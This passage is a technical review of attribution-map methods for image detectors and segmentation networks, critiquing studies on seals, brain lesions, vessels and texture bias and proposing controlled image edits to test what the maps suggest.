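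Each participant also answered three questions about ways to show the explanations for all detections in one picture. Polygons drawn around the important pixels got 89 of the 156 votes. Another 18 went to "None of the methods", mostly for images with more than nine detections or more than three overlapping ones.

#### The dog and the missing experiment

*DExT* gives an example of how easily people can read a story into a map. EfficientDet labelled a dog as a cat. The maps highlighted parts of the dog and a striped background along the edge of its body, and the researchers concluded that the model was "imagining a long tail", a feature common among the cats in COCO.

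This is a good hypothesis that would have taken only a few minutes to test. If the model is treating the stripes as a tail, covering them with a plain texture should lower the cat score and perhaps raise the dog score. Covering a similar area of background elsewhere would be a control. The paper reports no such experiment, so the tail is still just one possible interpretation of a noisy map. The dog's face may equally have looked like a cat's, with the stripes showing up in the map simply because they have strong edges.

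### Localization and stability on street scenes

Localization scores can detect when a map highlights the wrong skier. But as the ODSmoothGrad and Det-LIME tests illustrated, they penalize maps that faithfully show the model's use of context, and reward methods that build the location into the map. They can also underrate a map that stays on the object. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (2025) points out that explanations often highlight only part of an object, while the mask used to grade them covers all of it. If the model recognizes a bird by its beak, a faithful map should not highlight the wings, even though the mask includes them.

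Mastroianni and Sager-Müller (2024), in *Validation of ML Models from the Field of XAI for Computer Vision*, compared the plain gradient and LIME with two other methods on semantic segmentation of a street scene. They appear to have used a single photograph of Zurich, reduced to 512 × 256 pixels. They didn't include integrated gradients or test faithfulness. These are the results for cars:

| Measure | Gradient | LIME | Grad-CAM | Feature ablation |
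| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runtime in seconds | 18 | 144 | 4 | 117 |
| Change under different brightness (lower is better) | 0.005 | 0.194 | 0.043 | 0.199 |
| Coverage of the cars by bright pixels | 0.001 | 0.929 | 0.472 | 0.929 |
| Concentration of the map | 0.793 | 0.327 | 0.302 | 0.258 |

Feature ablation hides regions and measures how much the output changes. Its coverage matches LIME's to three decimal places for both cars and people, so the two methods probably highlighted the same regions.

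The gradient had near-zero coverage, and Mastroianni and Sager-Müller dropped the method because its heatmap was so hard to interpret. But they counted a pixel as bright only if it reached 0.8 of the map's range, which hardly any pixels can do when a few outliers set that range. Capping the outliers first could change the coverage considerably.

The stability figures have a similar flaw. The formula compares the average attribution of the original map with that of the map for a brighter or darker image. If every bright pixel moved from the cars to the sky, the average would stay the same, and the map would count as perfectly stable. A map that is almost entirely dark also has an average near zero however bright the image is, which probably explains the gradient's excellent score of 0.005. Comparing the maps pixel by pixel would avoid both problems.

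Even an accurately measured change in a map can be correct. If dimming the photograph makes the model rely on headlights instead of bodywork, a faithful map has to change too. Stability is most informative when the alteration leaves the target score and the mask unchanged.

### Tests on segmentation masks

A March 2026 benchmark compared two gradient methods, a method that masks regions and measures the effect, and a fused method that gives more weight to regions where the gradients and the masking agree. The deletion, insertion, stability and speed tests used three semantic segmentation networks and photographs from the Pascal VOC and SBD datasets.

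Region masking scored best on the deletion test. Elementwise gradients, which keep a separate gradient for each position instead of averaging over the image, were the most stable and the fastest. The fused method beat elementwise gradients on deletion in all 17 runs, but took longer because it also has to mask regions.

Region masking, which did best on deletion, came last on insertion on both datasets, with a gain of 0.097 on SBD and 0.031 on Pascal VOC. The other gradient method came first on insertion, with gains of 0.281 and 0.123. Broad maps tend to do better on insertion because they restore more of the object's surroundings early.

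The benchmark also measured how far the effects of removal spread outside the target region. On Pascal VOC, the elementwise gradients had a poor average of 0.982, mainly because DeepLabV3 scored about 2.565. The other two networks scored 0.265 and 0.116. As in the 2023 detector tests, the result depends heavily on the model.

We can infer little about Jacobian saliency or integrated gradients from these results, because the benchmark's gradient methods use the network's internal feature maps rather than the pixels. The deletion test may also favour region masking, since both hide parts of the image and record the loss. The results are still reasonable evidence that masking adds something to feature-map gradients, because the fused method consistently improved on them.

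A related test keeps only the highlighted pixels and checks how much of the mask the model still predicts. *MiSuRe Is All You Need to Explain Your Image Segmentation* (Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean, 2024) reports the Dice score between the new mask and the original one, and the size of the kept region relative to the object. The paper's own method starts from the predicted mask, widens it until the Dice score passes 0.9, and then removes as much of the region as it can while keeping the score high.

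On COCO photographs, the regions the method kept averaged 0.22 times the object's size, yet the Dice score was 0.81. The kept pixels lay mostly along the object's outline, which suggested to the researchers that the network relies on object boundaries in natural photographs. In abdominal scans, the method needed a region more than 11 times the organ's size for a Dice score of 0.80.

The outline result shows that an outline can be enough for the network to detect a train, but not that the network ignores the train's windows when they are visible. The method sets all other pixels to zero, so the network receives something close to a line drawing of a train on a black background. The shape of the kept region may itself reveal the train, as with the masked sunglasses in the layer-masking experiments.

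The threshold also affects this test. For RISE, the random-masking method, raising the threshold for highlighted pixels from 0.2 to 0.4 of the map's range lowered the Dice score on COCO from 0.883 to 0.639 and shrank the kept region from 9.2 to 3.0 times the object's size. Two methods are comparable only at a similar region size, so plotting the Dice score against region size is more informative than reporting the score at a single threshold.

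### Explain to Fix, and the comparison nobody has made

*Explain to Fix* comes closest to comparing the three methods on a detector. It ran integrated gradients and LIME on SSD300, a box detector, but left out the plain gradient because of its known problems with flat responses.

Gudovskiy and colleagues took 36 detections in 18 Pascal VOC photographs with overlapping objects and made high-quality reference maps with LIME, using 1,000 superpixels and 10,000 altered images. They then correlated each method's map with the reference, so their scores measure agreement with LIME rather than faithfulness. They acknowledge that this gives ordinary LIME an advantage.

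Maps from the second reference, the patch-hiding method, correlated at only about 0.2 with LIME's. When two references agree this poorly, at least one is a bad standard for judging a third method. The near-zero correlation for integrated gradients therefore doesn't show which maps better reflect the detector. Deleting each map's top regions and recording the detection's confidence would have been a more direct comparison, and 36 detections would have been enough for a first look.

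No published study seems to have run Jacobian saliency, integrated gradients and LIME on the same instance segmentation model. The nearest work explains individual objects with other methods. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024) adapts Grad-CAM++ to show which parts of a brain scan influenced the segmentation of one lesion. The adapted method computes gradients from that lesion's logits only, and keeps a separate weight for each position in a feature map so that other lesions don't appear in the result. The model segments lesions as a class, so it outputs no confidence score or box for each lesion, and the maps can explain only the mask.

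## What the maps have shown about learned features

Researchers have used attribution maps to argue that a detector relies on an animal's body, that a medical network compares a lesion with the healthy tissue around it, and that another network does not use anatomy. Each conclusion rests on the maps and any follow-up experiments. The case studies below cover a box detector, two semantic segmentation tasks and an image classifier.

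### Harbour seals on ice

In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025), whose group later developed Det-LIME, trained a Faster R-CNN to find harbour seals in drone photographs from Glacier Bay, Alaska. The detector had an average precision of 0.98 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on 76 test images.

The researchers made maps with LIME and with two methods related to Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and HiResCAM. In a typical correct detection, the maps were brightest on the seals' torsos and contours. The brightest pixel fell inside the annotated box for 125 of 132 boxes with LayerCAM, 122 with LIME and 92 with HiResCAM.

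The maps alone show little about contours. Like Det-LIME, this version of LIME favours regions near a predicted box, so its score partly results from that design. LayerCAM and HiResCAM use the backbone's last block, where one cell covers about 32 × 32 pixels. In one of the removal tests, the edits that made a seal disappear changed about 0.5% of a 640 × 640 image, an area roughly 46 pixels wide. A map with only one or two cells across that area can locate the evidence on the seal, but it can't separate the seal's outline from its body.

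In the follow-up experiment, an algorithm altered one superpixel at a time among those touching the seal's bounding box, always choosing the one that lowered the detector's confidence most. It stopped when the confidence fell below 0.5 or after 80 rounds.

| Edit | Average fall in confidence | Detections suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mask with a plain background colour | 0.97 | 97.33% |
| Replace with random noise | 0.87 | 80.00% |
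| Blur | 0.27 | 21.33% |

The percentages correspond to 73, 60 and 16 of 75 seals, so one of the 76 images seems to be missing from the count.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the detector relies mainly on "intact body contours and coherent feature patterns" and not on contextual shortcuts, but their tests support a weaker claim. Masking removes the seal's outline, texture, colour and darkness together, so it shows only that the detector depends on something in that area. This rules out a detector that detects seals from the ice alone. But the edits never changed the wider background, so they can't show whether the detector also depends on the ice.

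Blurring is more informative. Most detections survived it, so fine texture such as fur is probably not essential. However, a blurred seal is still a dark patch on pale ice, and a detector that responds to dark patches of about the right size would give the same result. Blur also removes some shape information. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found that a mild Gaussian blur removed about two thirds of the texture and one third of the shape information across 800 photographs.

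The detector's mistakes fit the dark-patch explanation well. Its false alarms included several patches of black ice, four dark shapes at image edges and one in open water. In the black-ice example, which had a confidence of 0.58, all three maps highlighted the ice. The maps locate the error, but the researchers' explanation, that dark ice resembles a seal, comes from the photograph.

A test in the appendix filled the superpixels with pure black. The paper reports a "100% flip rate" and infers that colour matters little, but that rate covers only the 40 of 76 images in which the edit succeeded. If the other 36 were failures, the detector often still detected a seal after part of it had turned black, as one would expect if darkness is an important cue.

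Two image edits would test whether the detector relies on contours or on dark patches. The first recolours the seal to match the ice and keeps only a thin dark outline. The second pastes a plain dark oval of the same size onto empty ice. A detector that relies on contours should still find the recoloured seal and ignore most of the ovals, while one that relies on dark patches should miss the seal and detect most of the ovals.

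### Brain lesions and the tissue around them

*Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* has a stronger set of follow-up experiments. It uses 4,023 scans from 687 patients and two types of MRI: FLAIR, on which lesions usually look bright, and MPRAGE, on which some look dark. The version published in February 2026 tests three networks, but the detailed figures below come from the preprint and are for one network, a 3D U-Net.

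Besides the Grad-CAM++ variant, the study adapts SmoothGrad to single lesions. For each of 50 noisy copies of the scan, it computes the derivative of every logit in the lesion with respect to every input voxel (a three-dimensional pixel). For each input voxel, it keeps the derivative with the largest absolute value, including its sign, then averages these derivatives over the 50 copies.

Taking the maximum makes large and small lesions comparable. Suppose an input voxel has a derivative of 2 for one of a lesion's 100 output voxels and zero for the rest. The maximum is 2, but the average would be 0.02, and even less for a larger lesion. However, the map is no longer the gradient of a single target score, because different input voxels can get their values from different outputs.

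The derivatives were positive inside the lesion and negative around it on FLAIR, and the reverse on MPRAGE. Brightening the lesion on FLAIR or darkening it on MPRAGE therefore raises the lesion's detection score, which matches how lesions look on the two scans. The signs are informative here, unlike with skis on snow, because the contrast between a lesion and its surroundings is so consistent.

The FLAIR derivatives were also larger in magnitude, with a median of 0.50 for the positive ones compared with −0.20 for the negative ones on MPRAGE, so the score is more sensitive to small changes in FLAIR. Measuring how many lesions the network would miss without MPRAGE would instead require replacing that scan with a neutral one.

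#### True and false detections

The U-Net found 3,050 true lesions and made 1,818 false detections. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* compares the highest value in each FLAIR map:

| Type of region | Median peak |
| --- | --- |
| Correctly detected lesion | 2.00 |
| False detection | 1.63 |
| Missed lesion | 1.20 |
| Healthy tissue | 0.47 |

The differences are highly statistically significant, but with thousands of regions, even heavily overlapping groups can differ significantly. It is more useful to know whether the maps help sort true detections from false ones. A follow-up by the same group, *Exploiting XAI maps to improve MS lesion segmentation and detection in MRI* (2024), gave numerical features of the maps to a simple classifier and reported a large improvement in detection. This is good evidence that the maps contain information about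 errors, though it doesn't identify which feature of the scan caused the errors.

#### Moving lesions and removing their surroundings

In 10 patients, the researchers copied a clearly visible lesion to other places. The network detected it in healthy white matter, but not in the black area outside the skull. Copying 3 mm of the surrounding tissue along with the lesion did not restore detection outside the skull.

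They then took 178 lesions with volumes of 90 to 120 mm³ (about 6 mm across if round), set everything outside each lesion to zero, and restored the surroundings in 25 steps, about 1 mm at a time. The network detected all 178 only once 7 mm of surrounding tissue was visible, a margin wider than the lesion itself. The scores stopped rising at 12 to 15 mm.

The restoration test suggests that tissue 30 mm from the lesion hardly matters for detection, although the derivatives there may be real. The gradient map alone would have given a different impression, because its values reached zero only at about 44 mm.

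Some of the failures could come from the artificial black edge around the lesion instead of the missing tissue. The copies in white matter avoid this problem because their surroundings were realistic, and the network detected them, but there were only 10 patients. A cleaner test would fill the surroundings of all 178 lesions with healthy tissue from elsewhere in the same brain.

### Does a vessel network use the vessel tree?

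Blood vessels form a branching tree, so a network could use the connections between vessels to decide whether a faint spot belongs to one. Garret, Vacavant and Frindel (2025), in *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?*, looked for signs of this in U-Nets trained on datasets of liver vessels (IRCAD) and brain vessels (Bullitt). They computed plain gradient maps for single output voxels at branching points, vessel ends and the middle of branches, using only voxels that the network had correctly labelled as vessel.

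In 99.7% of the liver maps and 94.6% of the brain maps, the positive attribution formed a compact blob near the chosen voxel. The median distance from the voxel to the blob's centre was 0.64 voxels for the liver and 0.20 for the brain. Attribution strength correlated only weakly with the vessel's thickness, number of connections and how tube-like it was. Garret and colleagues conclude that the network relies mostly on local appearance and makes little use of the vessel tree.

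That may well be true, but the maps can't establish it. A U-Net has shortcut connections from early layers to late ones, so an output voxel will usually be most sensitive to the input at the same position, whatever the network has learned. Garret and colleagues didn't make maps for background voxels, but they acknowledge that such maps would help show whether the blobs reflect vessels or just the queried location.

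In the liver maps, the average absolute gradient was 109 times as high inside the blob as outside, but the outside is so much bigger that it can still contain most of the total. If a scan patch has 64³ = 262,144 voxels and the blob has 500, the total absolute gradient is almost five times as high outside the blob as inside. Much of the outside gradient could be noise, but it could also include weak contributions from many connected vessels.

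The correlation between attribution strength and the number of connections could be zero even if the network used connections. If it used them equally for every vessel, attribution strength wouldn't need to vary with their number.

A researcher could test this directly by erasing a short stretch of the vessel tree some distance from the chosen voxel, filling the gap with nearby tissue, and recording the change in the voxel's logit. As a control, they could erase the same amount of ordinary tissue at the same distance. If both edits have the same small effect, the network probably doesn't use the connection that was cut.

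The blobs were larger and more variable in the liver scans than in the brain scans. The liver scans were noisier but also had larger vessels, so the study leaves the cause open. Adding noise to the brain scans would show whether noise alone enlarges the blobs.

### Volcanoes, meanders and sand dunes

Hsu and Li (2023), in *Explainable GeoAI*, compared integrated gradients with two other methods on a VGG16 classifier for eight natural features, such as craters and volcanoes. One was Grad-CAM. The other, occlusion, slides a black square across the image and records how much the class probability falls. They counted how many maps met each of six goals:

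| Goal | Images | Occlusion | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highlights several objects of the same type | 73 | 30% | 71% | 79% |
| Highlights several parts of one object | 214 | 31% | 81% | 89% |
| Matches the object's shape | 826 | 76% | 44% | 79% |
| Highlights the important regions | 826 | 81% | 58% | 87% |
| Stays clear when the image has several high-contrast areas | 207 | 86% | 87% | 53% |
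| Stays clear when object and background have low contrast | 152 | 82% | 78% | 50% |

The goals describe what a person would expect a good map to look like, so the percentages don't measure faithfulness. Occlusion scored low on images with several objects, but its maps may still be correct, since one volcano may be enough for the classifier.

In an image of an erupting volcano by the sea, occlusion and Grad-CAM highlighted the volcano's mouth, while integrated gradients also highlighted the plume of gas and the coastline. Hsu and Li treat the extra highlights as a weakness of integrated gradients, but a classifier could plausibly learn that plumes, and perhaps coastlines, indicate volcanoes. In another image, Grad-CAM highlighted the area around some sand dunes rather than the dunes themselves. Hsu and Li attribute this to a technical flaw in Grad-CAM. Erasing the plume, the coastline or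 the dunes' surroundings would show whether the classifier used them.

### Where, but not what

If a map highlights the edge of a seal, the detector may be using its outline, the change in brightness, its colour or its fur. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) calls this the difference between the "where" and the "what". The map shows the location, but people have to guess the feature, as *DExT* did with its imagined cat's tail.

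The problem gets worse when the relevant features of different classes are in the same place. According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), heatmaps for different bird species are almost identical because they usually highlight the head or upper body. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) found in user studies that the more alike the highlighted regions of two classes looked, the less the maps helped people understand the model.

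Segmentation adds another difficulty. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) point out that the map often resembles the predicted mask. Their method makes a separate map for each channel of a hidden layer and finds the training images in which that channel contributed most to the output. In one example, a channel that responded to vertical bars contributed to the segmentation of a horse, and its map highlighted a hurdle. The training images give a much better idea of the feature than a single heatmap does, although a person still has to name it.

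Dreyer and colleagues also switch off the most relevant channels and measure how much the output changes. This tests whether the model needs the channels, but not whether "vertical bar" is the right name for one of them. Pasting other vertical bars next to a horse could help to check the name.

#### Changing the texture but keeping the outline

The best evidence about actual instance segmentation models comes from editing images rather than from attribution maps. In *Trapped in texture bias?*, Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested 68 models, most of them for instance segmentation, including many versions of Mask R-CNN. They used a style-transfer network to give COCO photographs the textures of paintings. They changed the whole image in one version, only the objects in another, and only the background in a third.

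With the strongest style, the models kept on average 18% of their original accuracy when the whole image changed and 47% when only the objects did. Changing only the objects keeps their outlines clear, so the models can evidently use outlines. They still lost more than half of their accuracy, so they also depend on familiar texture.

Part of that loss comes from the editing process. The style-transfer network slightly distorts an image even when the style strength is set to zero, and this distortion alone reduced accuracy to 72% in the objects-only version. The new textures therefore account for the remaining fall from 72% to 47%. Without the zero-strength images as a baseline, the effect of texture would have looked about twice as large.

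Object size also matters. When only the background changed, accuracy on small objects fell to 63% of its original level, but it was already that low at zero style strength. Theodoridis and colleagues take this as evidence that models use context for small objects. The result shows that slight damage to the surroundings reduces accuracy, but a completely different background texture did no further harm on average. Accuracy on large objects was almost unchanged, at 101% with the strongest style.

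### Context or shortcut

Attribution on the background can mean that the model uses helpful context or that it has learned a shortcut, a pattern that works on the training images but fails elsewhere. The map looks the same in both cases. A tap, which D-RISE's maps highlighted, is good evidence for a sink. A hurdle is good evidence for a horse at a showjumping event but doesn't help a model detect horses in a field. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on where people will use the model, and a map of a single image can't show that.

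The lesion network's use of surrounding tissue seems legitimate, because lesions stand out by their contrast with healthy white matter. It could still be a weakness in patients with little healthy tissue around their lesions, and testing the network on such patients would be more informative than another map.

Swapping the background is the most direct test for objects in photographs. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) cut objects out of COCO images and placed them in scenes without other detectable objects. They tested five box detectors, including Faster R-CNN, YOLO26 and RF-DETR. The detectors missed 90% to 227% more objects, with Faster R-CNN affected most.

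In the least typical scenes, the share of objects for which the detectors proposed a well-overlapping box fell by 22.5%, while the confidence of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%. A gradient map with frozen proposals would therefore miss most of the loss in detection, while LIME with matching could capture it.

Pasted objects can look unnatural, and detection also got worse in the scenes where an object was most typical. Zlotnikov and colleagues therefore also checked unedited COCO photographs. Objects in the least typical fifth of scenes were missed 29% to 66% more often than those in the middle fifth. This result supports the main finding, though real objects in unusual scenes may also be smaller or harder to see.

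### Edits that would decide the question

An instance segmentation model makes these experiments easier because its mask shows which pixels to edit. As far as possible, each edit below changes only one property. Several come from the studies above, but most have not been tested as follow-ups to attribution maps on these models.

| Question | Edit | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the model need the highlighted background object? | Erase it and fill the gap | Erase an equally large background area that the map leaves dark |
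| Is the background enough on its own? | Erase the target object | Check for leftover shadows and reflections |
| Does the model need a typical scene? | Paste the object into an unusual scene | Paste it into another typical scene |
| Does it rely on surface texture? | Restyle the object inside its mask | Run the same process at zero strength |
| Does it rely on fine detail? | Smooth the object with a filter that preserves edges | Smooth a background area of the same size |
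| Does it rely on colour? | Turn the object grey, keeping its brightness | Turn the background grey |
| Does it rely on the arrangement of parts? | Cut the object into squares and shuffle them | Draw the same grid lines without shuffling |

Burgert and colleagues recommend smoothing with a bilateral filter, which averages nearby pixels only if their colours are similar. In their tests, it kept about 80% of the shape information, compared with 66% for Gaussian blur. Smoothing the seal images this way would be a better test of whether fur matters.

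The controls are necessary because every edit leaves traces. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measured the effect of edits on models that answer questions about photographs. Erasing the object a question was about changed the log-odds of the answer by 2.8 to 3.8. Erasing an object-sized piece of background changed them by 0.32 to 0.41, so a change of 0.3 from any other edit would mean very little. In 20 of 100 edited images, a detector still found the erased object, perhaps because of a leftover shadow.

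### From a few images to a model

Papers often include an image because its map is striking, so published examples overstate how often a model behaves that way. Researchers can avoid this by choosing detections at random, deciding in advance how to edit the image, and reporting how many detections changed. They should count correct detections, false alarms and missed objects separately, because the seal detector may use different cues for seals than for black ice.

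Small samples can easily miss exceptions. If an edit leaves all 10 tested detections unchanged, it could still change as many as 26% of detections overall, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. With 75 detections, the limit is about 4%. A large number of maps doesn't help if they come from the same few images. The vessel study analyzed more than 11,000 maps, but from only five test scans per dataset.

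Results from one kind of image may not apply to another. Burgert and colleagues found that classifiers relied most on shape in everyday photographs, on colour in medical images and on texture in satellite and aerial images. Evidence that a detector uses outlines in COCO images is therefore only weak evidence that a detector trained on drone images of seals does the same.
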